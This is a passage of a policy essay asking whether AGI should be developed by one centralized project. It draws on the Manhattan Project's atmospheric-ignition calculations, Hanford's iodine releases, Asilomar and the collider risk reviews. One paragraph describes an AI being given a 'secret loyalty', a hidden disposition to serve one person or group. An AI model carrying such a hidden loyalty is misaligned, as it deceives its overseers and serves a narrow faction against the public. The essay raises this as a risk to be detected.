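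Secrecy should make these problems worse. A plutonium plant's managers can count what it produces every month, while the harm to its neighbours may take decades to appear. If managers can also classify the evidence of harm, they can easily avoid blame. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, writes in *Catastrophe, Whistleblowing* that officials take reckless risks far more often than outsiders imagine, and that outsiders don't know this because officials conceal the risks with their subordinates' help. If he is right, known accidents understate the danger of secret programmes, and historians can correct this only when the archives open.

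A rival school of researchers is more hopeful. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts traces it to a group at Berkeley in the mid-1980s that included herself, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. The group studied organisations that do dangerous work every day with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features these organisations seem to share, including independent backups, constant training, a strong safety culture, and authority for the people closest to a danger to act at once. Such organisations also study their near misses.

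Sagan tested these ideas against the nuclear arsenal and concluded that backups, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made it safe. Believers in high reliability can reply that no American nuclear weapon exploded by accident during the Cold War. Sagan compares the superpowers' experience to walking across thin ice, where getting across once doesn't prove that the ice is safe.

The high-reliability school shows that a disciplined state organisation, such as an aircraft carrier, can do dangerous work well. But a carrier's crew repeats the same landings thousands of times and sees most mistakes immediately, whereas an AGI project would have to get some things right the first time. Compartmentalization would also make it harder for one team to learn from another's near miss.

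Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that reliability isn't the same as safety, because an organisation can reliably carry out dangerous plans. Hanford's workers could keep exactly to a schedule that involved releasing radioactive iodine, so more discipline would not have protected the people living nearby.

### A tentative verdict against one project

Forethought also leans against a single Western project, though not mainly because of accidents. It accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project might still compete and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition can even encourage care. Companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and they may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

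It is unclear how centralizing AGI development would affect a race with China. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause, but bureaucracy and reduced innovation could cancel the gain. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A government that had justified its project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead. Forethought is also unsure whether centralizing would make the model easier to steal. A single project would have more resources for security and perhaps fewer systems to protect, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks.

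Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Rival labs now have the expertise to recognise misconduct in an AI project and an incentive to expose it. A merger would leave fewer independent experts, which would make it easier to give an AI a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. This is partly a safety argument, because people who could detect a secret loyalty might also detect a model that was dangerous by accident.

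Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralization is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many researchers do, and accepts that a larger risk might outweigh its worries about power. Someone who was more worried about losing control of AI, and thought a single project would make that less likely, could accept most of the same analysis and reach the opposite conclusion. Forethought also thinks the difference between good and bad versions of a single project is larger than the difference between one project and several.

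### The market objection

Adam Thierer opposes government control for broader reasons in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the piece in June, as officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies. Thierer rejects both such stakes and outright nationalization.

Most of Thierer's case concerns innovation. Competing firms learn what works through trial and error, and he thinks this would stop if officials chose which firms and designs to support. He expects that firms would then put their effort into pleasing politicians, and that America would lose its advantage over countries with more centralized economies. He also worries about concentration of power, because he fears that a government with control over AI companies would use it to censor their models' output.

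Thierer says almost nothing about accidents. In his account of innovation, he assumes that people survive a failure and learn from it, which may not be true if they lose control of AI. He also counts extensive reviews and licensing among the drawbacks of nationalization, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse wants strict reviews.

Two of Thierer's examples bear on safety, though he uses them for other purposes. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. The AEC had a more direct conflict of the same kind because it regulated itself. Thierer also reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government might be just as reluctant to close a dangerous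 AI project if jobs, its prestige or a military plan depended on it.

### Where the two cases part

Careful people on both sides want outside review, but they disagree about what a project does when caution would delay it or embarrass its managers. We can test at least five of those disagreements against the historical record.

1. Does a secret project check for catastrophe? Supporters can expect people whose own lives are at stake to look hard, while critics expect a small group to settle for a convenient answer. The evidence to look for is who did the checking, whether anyone independent repeated it, and whether a bad result could have stopped the work.
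2. Does monopoly remove haste? If it does, a plant with no domestic competitor should have taken precautions that cost little except time. If managers hurried anyway, the pressure must have come from somewhere else, such as a foreign rival or a production target.
3. Does secrecy block learning? After an accident in a secret programme, other plants may never hear about it, or may hear and change nothing. Comparing secret programmes with more open ones could help to separate the effect of secrecy from ordinary institutional stubbornness.
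4. Does secrecy calm rival states? A hidden programme might give a rival less to react to, or leave it to imagine something worse. What matters is what each government believed about the other and what it built as a result.
5. Do competitive industries do better? A terrible record for secret programmes would be a weak argument for leaving AGI to companies if private industries handled comparable dangers just as badly. Where an industry did well, it also matters whether competition made it safe or whether regulators did.

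## Did the secret project check for catastrophe? The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, some of the Manhattan Project's physicists thought that the heat of an atomic explosion might cause nitrogen in the air to fuse, and that the reaction might spread around the planet. They couldn't settle the question by experiment, because a bad result would have killed everyone. A few people working in secret had to judge a risk to the whole world on paper, and the leaders of a secret AGI project would have to do roughly the same.

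### Berkeley, July 1942

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley in July 1942 to work on the physics of the atomic bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was interested in a bigger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) until its nuclei fused. He asked what the same heat would do to the air.

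Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview with the science journalist John Horgan that the question "caused great excitement" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Oppenheimer took it to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago and was well placed to help as the leading expert on the scattering of X-rays and on how very hot gases cool. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Compton collected Oppenheimer from the station and drove to a holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan to talk. Compton later wrote that they had agreed further experiments were needed.

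Bethe had meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could react in this way, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer on his return. Bethe had been sceptical from the start. He said in 1982 that he would not have bothered to travel to Michigan, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Nautilus dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943 and says he left from Los Alamos. Bethe remembered it as 1942, and Wiescher and Langanke also give that year and say he left from Berkeley. The date matters because it affects how hard the project would have been to stop. In the summer of 1942, General Groves had not yet taken command, nobody had chosen the Hanford site, and Vannevar Bush had not yet asked Roosevelt for $400 million. Abandoning the bomb then would have wasted little money, but the physicists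 would have believed they were leaving the weapon to Germany.

### Heating against cooling

Fusion releases energy when light nuclei join or rearrange. But nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they have to collide very fast to react. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons and a deuterium nucleus has one, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei at the same distance.

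For the air to burn, each reaction has to keep its surroundings hot enough for more reactions. The fragments from a reaction strike other nuclei and heat them. But hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off X-rays, called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"), when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes from the hot region. The inside of a star is opaque, though, which helps keep the star hot. In the Sun, energy takes something like millions of years to get out as radiation.

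The physicists compared the two rates by dividing one by the other:

safety factor = energy lost to radiation per second ÷ energy released by fusion per second

As long as this number stays above 1, burning air loses heat faster than it produces it, and the reaction dies out. The number depends on temperature, which fusion physicists measure in electronvolts. A million electronvolts (1 MeV) corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.

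The theorists returned to the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe told Horgan that Teller gave it to Konopinski, "a very good calculator". David Hawkins wrote the war-years volume of the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), in 1946 and 1947. He reported that the physicists gave the matter "the most careful attention" early in the project. They assumed that nitrogen would always undergo the reaction that releases the most energy, and as often as theory allowed. Under these assumptions, energy losses still exceeded gains by a factor of 60 at 3 MeV.

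That temperature was 100 times the one they had calculated for deuterium at the start of its reaction in a hydrogen bomb, and it exceeded the temperature of a fission bomb by even more. Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere. He wrote after the war, so his exact figures may come from later versions of the calculation, but he and Bethe both say the main work was done well before the first test.

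The theorists had better evidence for the cooling than for the heating. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* describes secret wartime experiments with a particle accelerator at the University of Notre Dame that helped confirm Compton's estimates of how a fireball would lose energy. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the theorists relied on the size of the nucleus and on a method that Teller and George Gamow had developed before the war to study the stars.

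### What the physicists knew at Trinity

The project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Shortly beforehand, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe thought that Fermi was trying to relieve the tension and that a few people may have accepted. Bethe said he had not worried about the atmosphere himself, but had worried that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, would fail and spoil the explosion.

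James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the atmosphere really had caught fire, because the flash was so much bigger and longer than he expected. He remembered that people had been joking about it a few minutes earlier.

By the time of the Trinity test, the physicists who had studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere had considered the question settled for years. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also reports that they knew before the test that ignition was impossible. People debating AI often get this wrong, describing scientists who thought they might destroy the world and went ahead anyway. Kokotajlo avoids the mistake when he predicts that an AGI project would have fewer calculations to rely on.

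The physicists did have some reason for doubt. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, but that the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions then had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was trying to reassure Fermi about a weapon he badly wanted to build, so he had a motive for making the earlier risk look larger by comparison. Still, Wiescher and Langanke also think that without measurements of the nitrogen reaction, nobody could strictly call ignition impossible. The physicists had settled the question by calculation, with a wide margin, and had shown the calculation to no one outside the project.

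Even Compton, whom Oppenheimer had warned about the danger, may never have seen the full answer. Bethe said that Compton hadn't read his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and that the fear was "still spooking in his mind" after the war. If Bethe was right, a senior manager kept worrying about the end of the world because compartmentalization or inattention kept him from learning what his own colleagues had found.

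### The report of August 1946

The detailed calculation that survives is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, usually known as LA-602. It is dated 14 August 1946, almost 13 months after the Trinity test, and stayed secret until the 1970s. Popular accounts often treat it as the study that allowed the test to go ahead. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, places it six months before Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but historians know of it only from references, so nobody can check how closely the wartime argument matched the one in LA-602.

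LA-602 follows a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever there is uncertainty. It assumes that every reaction between two nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 MeV, the yield when the pair turns into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), although many reactions would release less. It gives the nuclei a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which in effect means that any two nuclei that touch will react. It also assumes that all the released energy stays where it appears and heats other nuclei before any of it reaches the electrons.

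Under these assumptions, radiation still removed energy faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. In a passage that Wiescher quotes, the paper called this "disquieting" and found that the safety factor fell to "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature".

A factor of 1.6 would have been a narrow margin if a bomb could have heated enough air to 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before it stops, so most of the alpha particles would escape from a much smaller ball of hot air and take their energy with them. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* calculates that heating a ball 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would require the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The paper estimates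 that at most 1 per cent would, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes. The Trinity bomb split roughly one kilogram of plutonium.

The paper also considers a reaction whose heavier fragments stop sooner, so a ball about 7 metres in radius would be enough. That reaction releases less energy, which makes the safety factor larger. In a big enough ball of hot air, electrons would lose extra energy by colliding with escaping X-rays, which would cool the air further.

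The paper's last page is surprisingly cautious. It says that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because of the complexity of the argument and the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

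By then the bomb was no longer secret, so outsiders could ask questions too. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who specialised in high pressures, wrote to Bethe about a plan to explode a bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. The letter reached Groves, with no clear effect. The underwater test took place in July, three weeks before the date on LA-602. But Bethe had published a short reassurance about air and water in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March, so this time the public got some answer before the explosion.

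The missing measurement, which the secret programme's own scientists had asked for, came in the early 1950s, as the United States developed the hydrogen bomb. According to an account published by the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, a young physicist named Alex Zucker spent about nine months designing and installing a 63-inch cyclotron that could fire nitrogen nuclei at other nitrogen nuclei. He and Harry Reynolds found that the reaction was too rare to make ignition a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke report that Zucker later said nobody had directly told him and the other experimenters why the data mattered, for security reasons.

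In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a more general analysis in an open physics journal. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They calculated that igniting an ocean would require water with about 20 times as much deuterium as it has, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded. Bethe had correctly answered a question that Teller was right to raise, but a full treatment that any physicist could read and criticise came only 37 years after the discussion in Berkeley.

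### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck. In a 1959 article for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, she reported a conversation with Compton about the decision to go ahead. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculation gave slightly less, and the work continued. Some later accounts garble the figure. Horgan, for example, gives it as one in three million.

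Bethe rejected the whole idea in 1976. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he wrote, as quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus notes that many of the quotations in her article repeat, almost word for word, what Compton had written in a book three years earlier, and questions how much of the interview really took place. In Buck's favour, Compton lived until 1962 and never disputed the article.

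The physics also counts against Buck's version. A calculation like the one in LA-602 produces a ratio of cooling to heating and doesn't convert it into a probability such as three in a million. If Compton did use that number, it was probably his own limit on acceptable risk, or a rough expression of confidence that Buck mistook for a calculated result.

Compton's limit of three in a million is still worth examining because AI Impacts found no other documented attempt by anyone in the project to decide how much risk was acceptable. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that chance corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Compton weighed this risk against a possible Nazi victory, and in Buck's account he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher put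 the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at between 5 and 10 per cent, more than 10,000 times Compton's limit.

Nobody knows whether Compton could have enforced his limit. He ran one of the project's laboratories, and from September 1942 Groves commanded the whole project. The physicists had no agreed procedure for stopping and no safety official to appeal to. One of the scientists complained that the worry about igniting the atmosphere had got into a document that went to Washington, where every so often someone would notice it and send the question back down. The answer was always reassuring, so the record doesn't show how officials would have responded to a frightening one.

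In Germany the question reached Hitler, but the answer was less conclusive. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could be controlled with certainty or might continue without end. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. This fear didn't stop the German project either. Germany gave up on a bomb mainly because its physicists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war.

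### What a second team might have added

Ord gives the physicists credit for taking Teller's fear seriously and putting some of the world's best scientists on it, when many teams would have laughed. But he thinks the conditions were bad for finding the truth. Secrecy ruled out the external review that an ordinary academic paper gets, even though the survival of humanity might depend on the calculation. The scientists also wanted the bomb for their country, which gave them a reason to accept a reassuring answer. He also questions whether a handful of people in one country had any right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough.

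Very few people assessed the risk of ignition. Teller raised it, Bethe responded, and Konopinski, who had been at the same meeting in Berkeley, did the longer calculation under Teller. It is reassuring that Teller, who was the first to worry about ignition, also signed the report dismissing it. But he was also the keenest supporter of the hydrogen bomb, and a real danger to the atmosphere would have ended work on it.

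Ord suggests two remedies that would have been possible even in wartime. A "red team" could have made the strongest case against going ahead, including the case that even a tiny remaining chance of catastrophe was too much. A separate group of physicists could also have worked on the problem without seeing the first group's reasoning. People with security clearances could have done both. The project already duplicated work to get a bomb sooner, developing several ways of separating uranium at the same time.

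He supports his criticism with a later mistake. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers at Los Alamos expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The designers had predicted 5 megatons and got about 15, more than 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

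Radioactive fallout spread over inhabited islands to the east. People on Rongelap Atoll suffered nausea, burns and hair loss before the US Navy evacuated them about two days later, and many who were children then later developed thyroid growths. All 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, got radiation sickness, and one died that September. The wind contributed, but the unexpected yield made the fallout much worse. Ord calls the diplomatic result a minor international incident, which understates the harm to the islanders.

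Ord points out that the designers had spent much longer on this calculation than the Berkeley group had spent on whether the atmosphere could ignite, and that they knew more about fusion by then. He thinks people facing a risk of extinction should demand less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in their reasoning, and he is not sure the wartime physicists met that standard.

He and two colleagues, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, had already studied this problem in general. When experts announce that a disaster is practically impossible, most of the remaining risk may come from the possibility that their argument is wrong:

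P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose that disaster is impossible if the argument is sound, so the first part is zero. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total risk is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is more than three times Compton's limit. To get below the limit, the physicists would have needed to be about 99.7 per cent sure of their argument.

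A second team could have greatly reduced the risk, depending on how independent it was. If each team had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance of both being wrong would be 1 in 10,000, and the risk would fall to 1 in 10 million. But if half of each team's possible flaws came from a shared source, such as an untested textbook assumption, the risk would fall only to about 1 in 200,000, still above the limit. This is a reason to bring in people with different training, but a secret project would find them the hardest to recruit.

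The figures in this example are invented, and Castle Bravo is an imperfect guide to the real ones. Its designers had to predict the bomb's yield, and a threefold error was enough to hurt people. A threefold error in the ignition calculation would have cut the safety factor at 3 MeV from 60 to 20, but no bomb could heat enough air to anywhere near that temperature. It would also have pushed the lowest safety factor, 1.6, below 1, but only at temperatures even further out of reach. So an ordinary mistake about reaction rates could not have made Trinity ignite the atmosphere.

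The lithium error is more troubling as an omission. The designers knew the lithium-7 was there but wrongly assumed it didn't matter. A safety margin doesn't protect against a process that the calculation leaves out, and LA-602 acknowledges this when it mentions other modes of burning. Ord's evidence therefore makes a strong case for an independent check, but it doesn't show that the physicists were close to a disaster at Trinity.

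### How open science handled similar fears

Biologists faced a comparable decision in the early 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. AI Impacts describes how Paul Berg, a biochemist, planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and persuaded him to stop. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain such experiments. Many biologists disagreed with the request but complied.

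In 1975 scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California. The organisers also invited 12 journalists, possibly because they feared accusations of a cover-up after Watergate. The participants agreed to let most of the work resume under strict rules and to forbid the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then made the rules a condition of its funding. Berg said later that committee members had privately thought the risk was small or zero, but that nobody could say it was zero. He also concluded that they had overestimated the risk, and the authorities relaxed many of the rules over the following decades.

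The biologists had no theory from which to calculate their risk, so they knew less about it than the physicists had known about theirs, but they still paused. Pausing was much easier for them because they weren't at war, and a delay of some months would not have let an enemy build a weapon first. But the laboratories that stopped were independent and often competed with each other, so the pause is also evidence that rivals can agree to wait without first merging into one project.

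In 1999, particle physicists had to answer a fear closer to Teller's. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes heavy nuclei together, and news reports suggested that it might produce something that would destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director appointed a committee of physicists, who published their reasoning. They looked most closely at the danger from a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

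The committee thought theory alone was enough to rule this out. As a further check, it noted that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From that it calculated an upper limit on the risk of between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000, depending on its assumptions. Physicists writing for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the observed rate of exploding stars to set the limit at 2 in 100 million, which they called "safe and stringent".

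Because these papers were public, another physicist, Adrian Kent, could challenge them. He argued in 2000 that a limit of 2 in 100 million was not obviously safe. With six billion people alive, it allowed for 120 expected deaths over the collider's planned ten-year run. Nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public through something such as a radiation leak. Kent used the risks that regulators tolerate from radiation to propose a limit of one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, and a far lower one if future generations count.

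Kent's figures are less fair to the collider physicists than they look, because the physicists were giving an upper limit on the risk and not their best estimate. But he was right that they had calculated how large the danger could be without a good argument for how much danger was acceptable. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven committee described its limits as leaving a comfortable margin. In the final version, it said it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable.

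Openness made this argument possible, but it did not lead to an early review. The Brookhaven review appeared only a year before the collider started, and apparently only because the press had taken an interest. The collider still began running in 2000. Kent wanted scientists to agree on acceptable limits long before a risky experiment, and wanted people with no stake in it to take part. The US government owned Brookhaven, and this did not prevent an open review. The Manhattan Project's physicists had started their check earlier, three years before the test, but no outside critic like Kent could read it.

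## Did having no competitor remove the pressure to hurry? Hanford

Checking whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere took a few physicists' time and didn't delay the bomb. At Hanford, protecting the neighbours meant delivering plutonium later, so the plant better shows what managers do when caution causes delay. It is also a test of whether a monopoly makes people careful. No other American plant was racing Hanford to make plutonium, and no other country had an atomic bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. If competition made Hanford's managers hurry, they should have slowed down once the war ended.

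### What a longer wait would have cost

Hanford's reactors held uranium in cylinders called slugs, each 8 inches long and clad in aluminium. When a batch was ready, workers pushed fresh slugs in at the front of the reactor, and the old ones fell out of the back into a pool of water to "cool", which mainly meant losing radioactivity. The old slugs then went to one of two separation plants, where workers dissolved the aluminium in caustic soda and the uranium in nitric acid. The acid freed the iodine-131, which went up a 200-foot stack. *Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947* (Heeb, 1993) estimates that about 90 per cent of the iodine in the fuel reached the open air.

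Heeb gives a simple formula for the amount left in a batch:

iodine-131 (curies) = 24,200 × US tons of fuel × e^(−0.0862 × days of cooling)

A ton of fuel held about 24,200 curies of radioactive iodine when it left the reactor. After 37 days, a typical wait in the summer of 1945, it held about 1,000. After 100 days, it would have held fewer than five. Keeping the fuel in the pool for another nine weeks would therefore have prevented more than 99 per cent of the iodine release from the stack.

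A longer wait delays production only once. If a plant extends its wait from 37 days to 100, the next delivery of plutonium arrives nine weeks late. Monthly output then returns to its previous level, provided the plant's pools can hold the extra fuel. In the spring of 1945, a nine-week delay would have pushed the Trinity test into September and the Nagasaki bomb into October. After Japan surrendered, it would have briefly interrupted deliveries while no other country had a bomb.

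### Most of the iodine escaped after the fighting

In February 1986 the US Department of Energy, which had inherited Hanford, released about 19,000 pages of the plant's old records. A review panel then called for a full study, and in 1987 the department began the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction project. Research heads at universities in Washington and Oregon chose the 18 members of the panel that directed the project, so that the department wasn't judging itself. In 1990 the federal health department took over responsibility for the work.

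The project first estimated that Hanford had released 406,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1947. Researchers then found daily operating records in a warehouse, and Heeb raised the figure to 685,000, with a range of about 616,000 to 775,000. Average cooling times were two days shorter than the earlier source had suggested, which alone raised the estimate by 20 per cent.

By year, the releases were 2,139 curies in 1944, 555,089 in 1945, 96,284 in 1946 and 31,848 in 1947. ATSDR's *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, from a federal health agency, gives the project's estimate for the plant's whole history as 740,000 curies. About 93 per cent of the total therefore escaped by the end of 1947. Heeb's monthly figures can also be set against the course of the war:

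| Period | Who the United States was fighting | Iodine-131 released (curies) | Share of 1944–47 total | Monthly average cooling at T Plant (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1944 to April 1945 | Germany and Japan | 36,000 | 5% | 33–53 |
| May to August 1945 | Mainly Japan | 240,000 | 35% | 37–38 |
| September to December 1945 | Nobody | 281,000 | 41% | 38–53 |
| 1946 | Nobody | 96,000 | 14% | 58–92 |
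| 1947 | Nobody | 32,000 | 5% | 61–100 |

Only about 5 per cent escaped before May 1945, when Germany surrendered, and about 60 per cent escaped after August, by which time Japan had stopped fighting too. The National Academies, in *Summary and Conclusions*, attribute the releases to the urgency of recovering plutonium and write that the fuel cooled for only a few days. Heeb's reconstruction shows that it cooled for about five weeks or more, and wartime urgency can't explain why releases peaked in October 1945.

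Part of that peak came from a larger supply of fuel rather than from hurry. Fuel needed about 200 days at full power, so a lot of what the newer reactors had been irradiating since the winter came out in the autumn. An older summary that Heeb reproduces shows the plants dissolving 59 tons in August 1945 and 118 tons in October. But the workers didn't have to dissolve it so soon. T Plant's average wait before dissolving fuel was 37.6 days in September, the same as in May. If every batch dissolved from September 1945 to the end of 1947 had waited 90 days, Heeb's formula implies that the total release would have been roughly 20,000 curies instead of 409,000.

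### Precautions that no outsider demanded

Hanford became much cleaner without any pressure from voters, courts or newspapers. T Plant's average wait rose to 73 days in January 1946 and almost 100 by December 1947. The site's monthly releases fell from 92,000 curies in October 1945 to fewer than 300 in December 1947.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994, traced how Hanford's releases later fell. When the AEC took over in 1947, it promptly ordered a safety review, and its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". In 1948 a working group began to study the gases from the AEC's stacks. Its chair wrote that, with the risks so uncertain, "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present". The same year, Hanford began to install scrubbers and filters to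 catch the iodine. By 1949 daily releases had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime highs. The AEC did all this while regulating itself in secret, which shows that such an agency can correct its mistakes.

The wartime builders had taken some precautions too. The Army chose a site far from any large city, though this also helped keep the project secret. DuPont's engineers gave each reactor 2,004 fuel channels, about 500 more than the physicists' design called for. In September 1944 the first reactor shut down unexpectedly because xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing too many neutrons. The spare channels let the engineers load enough extra fuel to overcome this. They saved the production schedule and did not make people living nearby any safer, but they show that hurried engineers could still insist on an expensive safeguard.

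DuPont also proposed a practice evacuation. Groves refused, saying it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project". In this case the contractor was more cautious about safety than the state was.

Secrecy also made it harder to measure the contamination. In 1946 Karl Herde, a biologist at Hanford, spent a day visiting farms with two security agents who introduced him as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He pretended to be testing a new instrument for judging the health of livestock, and held a radiation probe to the animals' thyroids when the farmers weren't looking. Scientists didn't yet know that children received most of their iodine through milk, but farmers who thought they had met a livestock expert had no reason to ask whether the milk was safe.

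### The Green Run

In 1949 Hanford deliberately went back to dirtier methods for one night. After the Soviet test that August, the US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output by detecting the gases they released. It had already practised with flights near American plants, but at Hanford its instruments lost the trail after two miles because the site had cut its emissions so much. On 25 October, the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which had replaced DuPont as Hanford's operator, agreed to make a bigger release.

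In the early hours of 3 December, workers at T Plant dissolved about a ton of fuel with the scrubbers off. The fuel had cooled for only 16 days instead of the normal 90 to 100, and this "green" fuel gave the Green Run its name. ACHRE puts the release at about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, and Gizmodo's *The Secret 1949 Radiation Experiment* gives 7,000 to 12,000, two to three times what the planners had intended. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident released about 15 curies. The Green Run was almost certainly Hanford's largest release in a single day, but it added only about 1 per cent to what had already escaped by 1947.

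The plan required dry weather, a light or moderate wind from the west or south-west, and a layer of warm air that would keep the gases aloft until they had thinned out. The weather did not meet these conditions, but Jack Healy, of the division responsible for radiation safety, decided on the evening of 2 December to go ahead. The plume hung over the local area for several days before a storm carried it north-north-east. Contamination on some plants near the site was up to 400 times the level that officials then considered safe for livestock to eat permanently. According to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*, iodine settled on vegetation as far away as Kettle Falls, in northern Washington, and Klamath Falls, in southern Oregon.

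The participants later disagreed about who was to blame. Healy told ACHRE that he remembered no pressure from the Air Force. Carl Gamertsfelder, another of Hanford's radiation specialists, told a newspaper that "we didn't want the release to be done then". Herbert Parker, who managed the site, reported that month that the risk to personnel had been negligible, but that his radiation staff would resist another such release. A safety-minded project needs that kind of internal objection, but this one came after the release.

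Nobody warned the public. The military had a reason to hide the experiment's purpose, since the Soviet Union might have learned to disguise its plants, but it had less reason to hide the hazard. A warning to keep cows off fresh pasture need not have mentioned spying, though the planners didn't know about the danger from milk. The military seems to have gained little from the experiment. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work don't mention it, and a 1952 AEC report on detection methods includes it only in a list of times staff had used a certain instrument. The public first heard of the Green Run from the documents released in 1986.

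### Who would pay for the harm

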